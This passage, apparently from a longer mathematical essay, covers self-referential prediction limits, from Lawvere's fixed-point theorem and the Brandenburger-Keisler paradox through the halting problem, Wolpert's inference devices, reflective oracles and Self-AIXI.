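Each whole number from 0 upwards is the code of exactly one instruction. For "always output 4", u is empty and p is 0, so the code is 14. For "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2", p is 2 + 4 = 6, so the code is 98. The set {14, 98} is therefore both an element of the space and a function on it. It gives {4, 7} when applied to {1, 2}, but only {4} when applied to itself, because it contains neither 1 nor 2.

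Every permitted function is a list of instructions, and every such list corresponds to a set of code numbers, so the space contains all its own permitted functions. The table that Lawvere's theorem requires therefore exists, even though there are infinitely many possible answers. Cantor's theorem still holds, because most functions on these sets are not permitted. For example, the function that replaces each set with the set of all numbers not in it has no fixed point, but it breaks the first condition, because adding a number to the input removes that number from the output.

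A contrarian function can still exist in this space. Let 1 stand for yes and 0 for no, so that a set can contain a yes, a no, neither or both. The instruction "output 1 if the input contains 0" has code 4, and "output 0 if the input contains 1" has code 3. The set {3, 4} therefore swaps yes and no. By Lawvere's theorem it must have a fixed point, and it has two, the empty set and {0, 1}. So if a system reverses whatever answer it predicts for itself, its prediction can match its output only if the prediction contains neither answer or both.

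For any permitted function, we can reach a fixed point by starting with the empty set and applying the function repeatedly. For example, suppose a function adds 1 to every number in a set and then includes 0. It produces {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and these sets grow towards the set of all whole numbers, which is a fixed point. The contrarian function {3, 4} turns the empty set into itself, so the process stays at the empty set, which represents having no answer.

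Under this solution, a system can't act on the absence of information. It can't follow the instruction "output 1 if the input does not contain 1", because a 1 may still arrive. It can wait for a prediction of its own act, but it can't respond to not having received one.

Scott's spaces gave the first mathematical models of the untyped lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which any program can take any program, including itself, as input. Lawvere's theorem has a positive use there, as nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* notes. It implies that the language has fixed-point combinators, expressions that produce a fixed point for any function given to them.

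### The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox

Self-reference can also arise through someone else's beliefs. If Ann has a complete model of Bob, it includes what Bob believes about Ann. Brandenburger and Keisler's *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* shows that this can lead to a paradox even if we leave out Ann's and Bob's beliefs about themselves.

Here, a person's "assumption" is their strongest belief, the one that implies all their others. The paradox is that Ann can't believe that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she did, there would be no consistent answer to whether she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to Bob is correct, so she shouldn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't, then the assumption she attributes to him is incorrect, so she should.

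The meaning of "wrong" is unclear in this informal version, so Brandenburger and Keisler also prove a precise one. In their belief models, each player has a set of possible states, and in each state the player considers some of the other player's states possible. A player believes a statement if it is true in all the states they consider possible, and assumes it if it is true in all of those states and no others. One of Ann's states is *unseen* if, when she is in it, she believes that Bob rules it out.

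Suppose that Ann has a state x in which she believes that Bob assumes that her state is unseen. Let y be a state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x. There must be at least one, because the models require each player to consider something possible. In y, Bob considers all of Ann's unseen states possible and no others.

- If x is unseen, then in y Bob rules x out. But in y he considers every unseen state possible, including x.
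- If x is not unseen, then we can choose y so that in y Bob considers x possible. But in y he considers only unseen states possible, so x must be unseen.

Both cases are contradictory, so Ann has no such state. Brandenburger and Keisler call a belief model complete for a language if, whenever a statement in that language is true in some state of one player, there is a state in which the other player assumes it. They prove that no belief model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". In every model, at least one of six fairly simple statements, such as "Bob rules out nothing", is true in some state of one player but is not assumed by the other player in any state.

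Counting is enough to show that small models have gaps. Brandenburger and Keisler give a model of Matching Pennies in which each player has two possible moves and two types, where a type fixes what the player believes. Bob therefore has four states, one for each combination of move and type, and these form fifteen nonempty sets. Ann has only two types, so she can assume at most two of those sets. The theorem is more useful for infinite models. A language with a finite or countable vocabulary can define only countably many sets of states, so counting alone may not rule out an infinite model in which every definable set is assumed.

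In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) derive the paradox from a version of Lawvere's theorem. They combine the two players' beliefs into a single table whose rows and columns are labelled with Ann's states. The entry in row x and column z is 1 if, in state x, Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers z possible, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that, for every property p of Ann's states, she has a state in which she believes that Bob assumes p. In every state of Bob's that she then considers possible, he considers possible exactly those states of hers that have p. The row for her state in the table therefore has a 1 for each state with p and a 0 for every other state, so it represents p. Since this holds for every property, Lawvere's theorem implies that swapping 1 and 0 has a fixed point. It has none, so the supposition is false. The same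 argument works for longer chains, in which Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes something about Ann.

The theorem limits the range of beliefs that one model can include, but as with a single system, these gaps in the table don't prevent the model from being correct. Ann and Bob could be in states where each considers only the other's actual state possible. Each would then be right about everything the other believes, including what the other believes about them.

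### Where complete belief models exist

Some explanations of rational play need complete belief models. For example, Brandenburger, Keisler and Amanda Friedenberg relied on one to explain when rational players would eliminate weakly dominated strategies in successive rounds. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

Complete models do exist if the players need only be able to believe each statement, not assume it. Brandenburger and Keisler build a model in which, for every state of Bob's, Ann has a type that is certain he is in that state, and Bob has corresponding types for Ann's states. If a statement is true in some state of Bob's, Ann's type that is certain of that state believes it. A model can also be complete in one direction. Ann can assume anything about Bob if she has a type for every nonempty set of his states, and the contradiction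 arises only when Bob must also be able to assume anything about her.

Another solution is to remove "not" from the language while keeping "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". Brandenburger and Keisler prove that complete models exist for this language. In it, the players can say that Ann thinks Bob may be in a state in which he considers her own state possible, but they can't say the negation, which is that her state is unseen.

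Abramsky and Zvesper obtain complete models by a method computer scientists use to define data types in terms of themselves. They look for types for Ann that match the permitted sets of Bob's states one to one, and types for Bob that match the permitted sets of Ann's states in the same way. If every set of states were permitted, there would be too many sets for the types to match. One of their solutions uses a class of Scott's domains.

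Game theorists often describe beliefs with probabilities instead. In a probabilistic type space, each of Ann's types assigns probabilities to Bob's possible moves and types, and each of Bob's types does the same for Ann's moves and types. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed such a space that includes beliefs about beliefs to every depth, and Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave another construction in 1993. In these spaces, every permitted probability distribution over Bob's moves and types is the belief of some type of Ann's.

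Brandenburger and Keisler credit the topological assumptions behind many of these constructions, rather than the use of probabilities, with removing the paradox. Such assumptions restrict which beliefs a type must be able to hold. For example, a standard probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 assigns probabilities only to sets that can be built up from intervals, and its values on the intervals with rational endpoints determine all the others. There are therefore no more of these distributions than numbers from 0 to 1, so a space with as many types as numbers can have a type for every distribution.

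In 1998 Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet constructed a universal type space without topological assumptions, but they still assigned probabilities only to certain sets of states, called measurable sets. Some restriction of this kind appears to be necessary. Brandenburger and Keisler cite a result by Martin Meier, who studied beliefs that assign probabilities under slightly weaker rules than usual. Meier showed that if some sets of states may go without a probability, there is a model into which every other model of this kind fits in exactly one way, but that no such model exists if every set must have a probability.

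## Why a system can fail to predict its own next act

The contrarian system in the previous section looked up a prediction of its answer in a fixed table and gave the opposite answer. The recursion theorem shows that a program can compute with its own text, so we can build a contrarian system for any predictor.

### A program that defeats a given predictor

Suppose someone supplies a command called `predict`. We give it the text of a program that prints a single digit, either 0 or 1, and it returns a forecast of that digit. We can then adapt the earlier program that counted its own characters:

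```
t = ['me = "t = " + str(t) + "".join(t)', 'print(1 - predict(me))']
me = "t = " + str(t) + "".join(t)
print(1 - predict(me))
```

As before, `me` holds the program's whole text. The third line now runs the predictor on this text and prints 1 minus the forecast, so the program prints 1 if the forecast is 0 and 0 if the forecast is 1. The forecast is wrong in both cases, even though the program is deterministic and the predictor has its full text.

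The argument holds whatever method `predict` uses. If `predict` runs the program to see what happens, it reaches the third line, which calls `predict` on the same text again. This repeats forever, so `predict` never returns and the program prints nothing. If `predict` instead gives up after a million steps and returns 0, the program prints 1.

A different predictor can get this program right. For example, `predict2` could run `predict` on the program's text and return the opposite. But if we replace `predict` with `predict2` in the program, we get a new program that `predict2` gets wrong. So every predictor fails on some program, though another predictor can get that program right. A predictor that always returns 0 is right about any program that prints 0.

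### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. To show that no program can solve it, *Undecidability everywhere?* describes an agent that passes its own code to a prediction subroutine and then does the opposite of what the subroutine predicts.

Suppose a command `halts` takes the text of any program and always correctly returns yes if the program eventually stops and no if it runs forever. We can then write a program that rebuilds its own text and runs `halts` on it. The program loops forever if the result is yes and stops if the result is no. Either result is wrong, so no such command exists.

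Particular cases can still be easy. As *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) points out, we can run a machine and see what happens. If it stops, we have the answer, but if it is still running after a million steps, we may not know whether it will stop later.

If a machine has limited memory and no input, we can always run it long enough to find out whether it will ever stop. A machine with n on-off switches has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. An outsider can check this with a copy of the machine and a counter. The machine can't check itself in the same way, because its memory has no room for both the copy and the counter.

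In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applied the halting problem to people and other systems that make yes-or-no decisions. If a computer can simulate their reasoning, no general method can always determine whether they will reach a decision, let alone which one. Better methods can fail less often, but none can avoid failure altogether. Such a system must sometimes answer wrongly or say that it doesn't know when asked about its own future decisions.

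### What the contrarian argument assumes

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a red bulb and a blue bulb, and exactly one of them will light at noon. At 11:59, a predictor with complete knowledge of the box and unlimited computing power must press a red or a blue button to record its prediction. A sensor detects which button the predictor presses, and a simple circuit then lights the other bulb.

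The predictor fails because the prediction arrives before the act, the box can read it, and the box can do something other than what was predicted. If any of these conditions is missing, the prediction can be right.

The predictor can succeed if it may wait until 12:01 and look at the bulbs, or if it seals its prediction in an envelope so that the sensor can't detect it. Takács gives the example of someone who predicts how Jacob will vote and posts him the prediction. Jacob reads it only after voting, and can then confirm that it was right. But an envelope isn't enough if the system can work out the prediction for itself, as the contrarian program did by running the predictor on its own text.

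If the box can read the prediction but doesn't always act against it, the result depends on how the box responds. With two bulbs, there are four possible ways to respond:

| Type of box | Bulb that lights after "red" | Bulb that lights after "blue" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lights red | red | red | red |
| Always lights blue | blue | blue | blue |
| Follows the prediction | red | blue | red or blue |
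| Reverses the prediction | blue | red | none |

A correct prediction is a fixed point of the box's response, meaning that the box does what was predicted when given the prediction. Only the last box has no fixed point. A system with ten options has 10¹⁰ possible rules for responding to predictions, and 9¹⁰ of them, about 35%, have no fixed point. So a prediction can affect an act without making itself false.

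In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) disputes an earlier claim that a prediction can't take account of how learning it will affect its subject. Engineers routinely account for such effects using adaptive control. A predictor that knows how a system responds to announcements can look for an announcement that will come true.

The box that follows the prediction makes every prediction self-fulfilling. The predictor is always right, but it doesn't need to know anything about the future, because pressing either button lights the matching bulb. Similarly, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making depositors withdraw their money. A forecast that the bank would survive might also have come true.

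Kurt Gödel thought that people could know their own future acts if they had no wish to defy the prediction. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, by Calude, Campbell and colleagues, reproduces notes by Rudy Rucker on Gödel's view. According to these notes, Gödel held that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that no mischievous person would ever learn it. He saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because "one does not deliberately do the opposite of what one wants." This reasonably describes someone who predicts that they will keep a promise and then keeps it, but it doesn't explain what would stop a mischievous person from learning the theory.

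The argument also assumes that the predictor must name one definite outcome. The next section considers predictors that give odds instead.

### Popper's calculating machine and MacKay's brain scientist

In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), Karl Popper asked whether a calculating machine could predict everything in a world governed by classical physics. As Takács describes it, the machine has access to all the laws of nature and can do any calculation, but it is a physical object and part of the system it has to predict.

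Popper argued that a machine that predicts other systems can't avoid having to predict itself. Suppose one of those systems receives information about the machine. The system's behaviour then depends on the machine's, so the two form a single system. To predict the other system, the machine must predict its own behaviour. Popper used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that it can't always do this, and concluded that even a classical universe is indeterministic.

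The argument that the two systems become one is sound, and the box with the bulbs illustrates it. But having to predict oneself is an obstacle only for some tasks. The machine can easily predict a box that follows its announcements, provided it can decide which announcement to make. Popper's conclusion about the universe also depends on defining determinism as the claim that a machine inside the universe could predict everything. If determinism means only that earlier states fix later ones, a machine's failure to predict is no evidence against it.

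Donald MacKay, who studied the brain as an information-processing system, made a different argument in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He developed it in a 1967 lecture, where he supposed that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that a computer can obtain all the relevant facts about the brain without disturbing it. The computer could then correctly predict a person's brain state and choices, as long as the person did not learn the prediction.

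Now suppose the person is offered a complete description of what their brain state will be in a minute. If beliefs are brain states, believing the description changes the person's brain state. A description that leaves out this change would be false if the person believed it. The scientist could instead calculate a description that allows for the effect of belief, but it would be true only if the person believed it. So no complete description would be true both if the person believed it and if they didn't, and MacKay regarded the person's choice as logically indeterminate in this sense.

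The argument is strongest for complete brain states. A description of the choice alone leaves out almost everything about the brain, so it may stay true after the person learns it. Someone who learns that they will order paella has a slightly different brain state, but may still order paella.

Takács uses MacKay's scenario to argue that nobody can predict their own decisions. If the laws L and a person's brain state S imply the decision P, then learning P changes the brain state to S′, from which a different decision P′ may follow. Taking account of P′ changes the state again, and so on. This process settles on red after at most one correction for the box that always lights red, but alternates between red and blue forever for the box that reverses predictions. Takács's argument therefore shows only that learning a prediction can change a decision.

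### Predictors inside and outside the universe

Later philosophers called this problem the paradox of predictability. Anyone can build a simple device that makes a predictor's announced prediction false, even though it seems that a predictor with complete knowledge should be able to predict every event in a deterministic universe.

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), Stefaan Cuypers and Stefan Rummens distinguished external predictors, which are outside the universe, from embedded predictors, which are part of it. In their example, an embedded predictor writes 0 or 1 on a slip of paper, and a device then produces the other digit.

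Takács reports that they gave three necessary conditions for the paradox: the predictor must be embedded, the system must learn the prediction, and the system must then act against it. An external predictor has no causal contact with the system, so its prediction can be correct. On this view, the paradox does not show that events in a deterministic universe are unpredictable in principle. In 2019, Jenann Ismael similarly took devices of this kind to show that a predictor inside a deterministic universe can't do everything Laplace imagined.

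Victor Gijsbers objected in *The Paradox of Predictability*, published online in 2021, that a predictor outside the universe can still fail. If the predictor follows an algorithm, a device inside the universe might follow the same algorithm, work out the prediction and do the opposite. The predictor would then be wrong even though it never revealed its prediction. Gijsbers concluded that the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof about the halting problem, and that it therefore shows a real limit on prediction, even for someone with perfect knowledge of deterministic laws.

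His objection works only if the device can finish the calculation before it has to act. Suppose a universe runs in discrete steps, like a computer. An outsider can simulate it step by step to find out which bulb lights at noon, however long that takes. The device would have to finish the same simulation of its whole universe, including itself, before noon, and it can't. Turing's proof is more relevant to questions with no deadline, such as whether the bulb will ever light.

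Rummens replied to Gijsbers in 2024, arguing, according to Takács, that the appeal to Turing was a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents, and that a prediction is a physical event, such as a record in a computer's memory. Takács sides with Gijsbers and also claims that the paradox refutes scientific determinism, which she defines as the view that every event is predictable in advance. The paradox does refute that view if the predictor must announce its predictions inside the universe. But the circuit that defeats the predictor is deterministic, since it follows a fixed rule at every step and must do so reliably to succeed.

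### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert proved limits on prediction that don't depend on how a device computes. He starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe and defines an inference device as two functions on these histories. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its yes-or-no answer, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

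Let Γ be a variable with at least two possible values, such as the weather at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ, it has a setup x such that in every history with that setup, its answer is yes exactly when Γ = γ. That is, for each value, the device can be set up so that it always answers correctly whether Γ has that value.

This definition is generous because it doesn't matter how the device arrives at its answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example with three histories, where one setup occurs in only one of them. The device answers "no" in that history, which counts as success because "no" happens to be the right answer.

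No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Is your answer no?" In every history with that setup, its answer would have to be yes exactly when it was no, which is impossible. The question "Is your answer yes?" causes no difficulty, because either answer would be correct.

Two devices can also limit each other. Wolpert calls devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. The following table gives two distinguishable devices, operated by Bob and Alice, in a universe with only four possible histories:

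| History | Bob's setup | Alice's setup | Bob's answer | Alice's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| b | 1 | 2 | no | no |
| c | 2 | 1 | no | yes |
| d | 2 | 2 | yes | no |

Bob's device infers Alice's answer. With setup 1, his answer always matches hers, so he correctly answers "Is Alice's answer yes?" With setup 2, his answer is always the opposite of hers, so he correctly answers "Is Alice's answer no?" Alice's device doesn't infer Bob's answer, because with either of her setups, her answer matches his in one history and differs in another.

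No rearrangement of the table would let both devices succeed. If both succeeded, Bob would have a setup x₁ for the question "Is Alice's answer yes?", which guarantees that their answers match. Alice would have a setup x₂ for the question "Is Bob's answer no?", which guarantees that their answers differ. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both x₁ and x₂, and in that history their answers would have to both match and differ, which is impossible. If one switch set both devices, x₁ and x₂ might never occur together, and each device could infer the other.

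Wolpert relates these results to Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the present state of the universe. In a deterministic universe, the intellect's answer is yes in some of the possible states at 11 o'clock, and the laws of physics carry those states forward to a set of states at noon. If the intellect is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside this set, it can't answer correctly, because the question is about its own answer. More computing time doesn't help, nor does waiting until after noon to answer. Adding a second predictor to correct the first doesn't help either, because the two together form a new device with its own unanswerable question.

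These results hold in finite universes, as the table shows, whereas Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory. They also hold for devices that could solve the halting problem. But much can still be predicted. Wolpert proves that for any single variable, some device can infer it. He also notes that the limits often don't matter in practice, because we want answers to particular questions, not every possible one.

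### How long it takes to predict a decision

Even when a computer can predict every decision, it may not do so in time. Lloyd included this limit partly in response to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that how long a computation takes often matters more in practice than whether it is possible.

Suppose every decision-making program has a deadline of T steps, where T depends on the length of its input, and failing to answer by the deadline counts as no. We can then predict any decision by running the program until the deadline. Could a general method predict any decision within T steps?

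We can number the programs and the problems they have to decide. If a predictor could determine any program's answer to any problem within T steps, we could write a program that predicts program k's answer to problem k and gives the opposite answer, all within the same limit. On the problem with its own number, this program would have to give the opposite of its own answer. It can't avoid the contradiction by running forever, as the diagonal program in the first section did, because it has to finish within T steps. So no such predictor exists. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns introduced this method in 1965. The result, now called the time hierarchy theorem, is that programs with enough extra time can solve problems that no program can solve within the original limit.

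Lloyd notes that about T² steps are enough to compute the reversed answers, and later versions of the theorem need far fewer. For example, if the limit is n² steps for an input of length n, a program allowed n^2.0001 steps can simulate any given program that keeps to the limit, once n is large enough. So the theorem doesn't stop Alice from predicting Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he has and enough information about him. She can put her prediction in an envelope and show it to him afterwards. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines prediction as getting a result before the machine itself does, and it likewise notes that a modern computer can outrun an older one.

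A machine that predicts itself by simulation can fall behind its own activity. Suppose it needs ten steps to simulate one. If it starts simulating itself from the beginning, then after 1,000 steps the simulation has reached step 100. The simulated machine is also simulating itself and has reached step 10. Like Royce's maps, each simulation contains a smaller one, and all of them lag behind the real machine. Even if simulating a step took only one step, the simulation would never get ahead of the machine.

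Shortcuts can speed up some predictions, but a universal computer can't always reach the result of a computation faster than the original program did. Calude and colleagues argue that among all the programs that produce a given result on that computer, at least one takes the least time. The computer can't reach the result sooner than that program does, because doing so would require an even faster program. So it is too slow to predict some of its own actions, although it may predict the slower ones well in advance.

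Lloyd summarises his result as "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He thinks this explains why people feel free, since they can't know what they will decide without going through a process at least as long as making the decision. But the theorem only implies that a method that works for every program must sometimes be slow. A program might calculate for a million steps and then print 0 whatever the result, and anyone who notices this can predict its output immediately.

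One of Lloyd's examples illustrates the difference. For years, he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and always ordered the same dish. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order because she remembered his past orders. She didn't have to simulate his brain. Lloyd could have used the same evidence to predict his own choice. Yet under his proposed test for belief in free will, anyone who reasons like a computer, can model their own behaviour and claims to predict their own decisions must be lying. That only follows if they claim to predict all of their decisions.

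### Keeping the forecast away from the act

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, a preprint from August 2026, turns the contrarian program into a design for a laboratory experiment. The design can be adapted to any deterministic predictor with a fixed deadline. The experiment's controller runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself, then makes the experiment record the opposite of the forecast.

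The proposed version uses a single photon in a Mach-Zehnder interferometer, which splits a beam of light into two paths and recombines them. In an ideal device, leaving the paths unchanged sends the photon to detector 0, and shifting the phase of one path by half a wavelength sends it to detector 1. The controller shifts the phase if the forecast is detector 0 and leaves it unchanged if the forecast is detector 1. The preprint doesn't report carrying out this test. A successful test would show that the circuit works as designed, but the impossibility already follows from the proof.

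The design is more useful for showing which connections to avoid. The contradiction requires a path from the experiment's description, through the predictor, to a control that affects the result of the same run. The preprint argues that current quantum hardware could support such a path but doesn't include one by default, and it calls a system "Gödel-safe" if its design blocks the path. Engineers can still record the description, check it or use it to set up later runs.

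Blocking the path removes this particular guarantee of failure, but it doesn't make the predictor accurate. It also makes the system less flexible. If the controller can't use a forecast during a run, it has to wait until the next run to correct any problem the forecast reveals.

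## Consistent self-prediction with probabilities

A predictor that must say "red" or "blue" is always wrong about the box that reverses predictions, but one that can give a probability is sometimes right. If the box lights red with probability 1 − r when the forecast for red is r, a forecast of 1/2 is correct. More generally, if the box lights red with probability g(r) and g is continuous, some forecast is correct, because the graph of y = g(r) must meet the line y = r.

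Allowing probabilities doesn't guarantee consistency. A box could always light red when the forecast for red is below 1/2, and always light blue otherwise. Any forecast below 1/2 is then wrong because red is certain, and any other forecast is wrong because red is impossible. The graph of g jumps from 1 to 0 and never meets the line. To stay consistent, a predictor has to prevent such a box from detecting exactly which side of 1/2 the forecast is on.

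### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a predictor that gives consistent answers about programs that can consult it. The predictor is an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult and that need not be computable. The programs can also toss coins, so a program M has some probability of printing 1. Each query specifies a program M and a fraction p, and the question is whether M prints 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle, even about itself.

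The oracle is reflective if it obeys three rules for every fraction p and every program M that stops with probability 1 and prints 0 or 1:

- If M prints 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If M prints 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed odds.

Each answer is independent of the others, even when a program repeats a query.

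The standard example is a contrarian program M. It queries the oracle on whether M will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that M prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, M would print 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no and q would be 0. Both are contradictions, so q is 1/2. M then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

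M doesn't generate any randomness itself, so its behaviour is random only because the oracle's answers are. The odds are correct, but no one can work out from them which digit M will print.

M could try to detect the tie by asking the question twice, since the oracle gives different answers only if there is a tie. Suppose M prints 1 only if both answers are no. It then prints 1 with probability (1 − q)². The oracle is consistent if this equals 1/2, which makes q equal to 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. However many times M asks, the oracle may give the same answer every time, so M can't reliably recognise a tie.

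A program can still estimate its own probability to any precision by comparing it with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But it can't always determine whether the probability exactly equals a given threshold. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the reason the diagonal argument fails here.

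The rules don't always determine the oracle's answer. If a program prints 1 when the oracle says yes and 0 when it says no, the oracle can say yes always, never or half the time without breaking the rules. As with the box that follows predictions, more than one forecast would prove correct.

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to model players who predict one another. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other and play well, because whichever one was going to lose would switch. An oracle for the ordinary halting problem doesn't help, since it can't in general predict programs that consult it. With a reflective oracle, each player can ask which move has the higher expected payoff and make it. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players then reach a Nash equilibrium,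 in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads half the time at equilibrium.

### Why such an oracle exists

The proof starts with a guess that assigns each query a probability of being answered yes and each program a probability of printing 1. In an acceptable revision of the guess, a program's probability is the average of the guessed probabilities after each of its possible next steps. A query's probability is 1 if the guessed probability that its program prints 1 is above p, is 0 if it is below p, and can take any value from 0 to 1 if it equals p. A guess that is an acceptable revision of itself gives a reflective oracle.

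For the contrarian program M, the guess reduces to one number, q. If q is below 1/2, the only acceptable revision is 1, and if q is above 1/2, it is 0. If q is exactly 1/2, every number from 0 to 1 is acceptable. The graph of acceptable revisions against q runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2 and continues along the bottom, so the vertical part crosses the diagonal. If the oracle had to give a definite answer to ties, the vertical part would be missing and the graph would jump over the diagonal.

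Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to more dimensions. Roughly, it requires that every guess has an acceptable revision, that any mixture of two acceptable revisions is also acceptable, and that acceptability carries over to limits. Because there are infinitely many queries, Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version.

### Limit-computable oracles

The theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists, but no program can compute one. If a program could, we could write a contrarian program that calculates the oracle's answer instead of asking for it. This program would estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle says yes when asked whether the program itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2. It would then print 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because the program uses no randomness, the oracle must say yes with probability 0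 or 1. An estimate to within 1/3 is enough to tell which, so the program's output would always contradict the oracle's answer.

However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can produce an endless series of estimates that approach the correct value. We can stop the program at any time and use its latest estimate, but we won't know how far off it is.

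Leike and colleagues' program works through an infinite list of all queries. At stage k it considers tables that answer only the first k queries, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs named in those queries for k steps and rejects any table that conflicts with the results. It then tries to extend the remaining tables, and backtracks if it reaches a dead end. They also show that no method of solving the halting problem works with every reflective oracle, because random answers hide too much information.

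### The converse Lawvere problem

Lawvere's theorem shows that if a table represents every permitted map, then fixed points exist. Continuous maps from the interval of probabilities [0, 1] to itself do have fixed points, so we can ask the converse question of whether a matching table exists. Garrabrant (2017) posed this as an open problem in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, asking whether there is a space X, with some notion of nearness, and a continuous way of assigning to each element of X a continuous function from X to [0, 1], so that every such function is assigned to some element.

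Garrabrant wanted a theory in which agents observe other agents as part of their environment. Each element of X is an agent that observes another agent and then takes one of two actions. Its function gives the probability that it takes the first action, for each agent it might observe. The conditions require that similar agents respond similarly and that, for every continuous way of responding to agents, some agent responds that way. Garrabrant also had a mathematical motive, since with such a space one could derive the fixed-point theorem for continuous functions on the interval from Lawvere's theorem.

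The usual diagonal argument can't rule out such a space, because the argument needs a map without a fixed point. It does rule out the corresponding space for a circle, since a rotation moves every point. Sam Eisenstat proved that the assignment can't be a homeomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. If it were, we could choose a fixed point for every continuous function in a way that varied continuously with the function. But a gradual change in a function can create a new fixed point far from the old one and then remove the old one, which forces the choice to jump.

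Several people proposed answers in reply to the post:

- One suggested building X from infinitely many separate intervals, but later withdrew the idea as wrong.
- Another used extremely long strings of 0s and 1s. After Alex Mennen pointed out a problem, the proposal needed one notion of nearness for the agents that respond and another for the agents they observe.
- A third pointed out that a space representing all continuous functions from itself to itself would be enough, if it also contained a copy of the interval from 0 to 1 onto which the whole space could continuously collapse without moving the copy.

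Scott's space of sets of whole numbers represents all its own continuous functions, but it doesn't contain the required copy of the interval. Every set extends the empty set, so a continuous function's output for any set must extend its output for the empty set. No probability extends another, so every continuous function from this space to the probabilities is constant. None of these proposals solved the original problem.

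Another reply cast doubt on the continuity requirement. In Matching Pennies, the best response switches abruptly when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2, so no agent in a space that requires continuity could play perfectly against every opponent.

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017), Garrabrant asked for a space with a stronger property, which would guarantee an agent called FairBot. FairBot's probability of cooperating with any opponent equals the opponent's probability of cooperating with it. The space would also contain UnfairBot, whose probability of cooperating is 1 minus its opponent's. When they meet, both cooperate with probability 1/2. Garrabrant noted that reflective oracles already allow a true FairBot and may provide everything he wanted from the space, though in a more complicated way.

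### Agents that predict their own policy

AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and works out the best plan. Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through plans. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will go on to behave as predicted.

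Self-AIXI's self-model is a weighted average of many policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions from past experience. If its own policy has some weight in this average, its predictions of its own actions become accurate as it gathers evidence. But an agent that averages over a class of policies often ends up with a policy outside the class. Adding that policy to the class changes the average, which may change the agent's policy again. Catt and colleagues assumed that the class contained the agent's policy but didn't construct such a class.

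Wyeth and colleagues constructed a class containing every policy that a program with a reflective oracle can follow. Such a program can compute the average of these policies as precisely as it needs to and use the oracle to choose the best action given that average. When two actions are equally good, the oracle may choose between them at random. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore in the class, so the agent can have consistent beliefs about it. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, but they consider it reasonable for a single agent to use the same oracle to model itself and its environment.

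Accurate self-prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose pressing a button loses an agent 1 point but unlocks a lever that earns it 10. If the agent wrongly predicts that it wouldn't pull the lever, it expects only to lose a point, so it never presses the button and never discovers its mistake. All its predictions about what it actually does can still be right.

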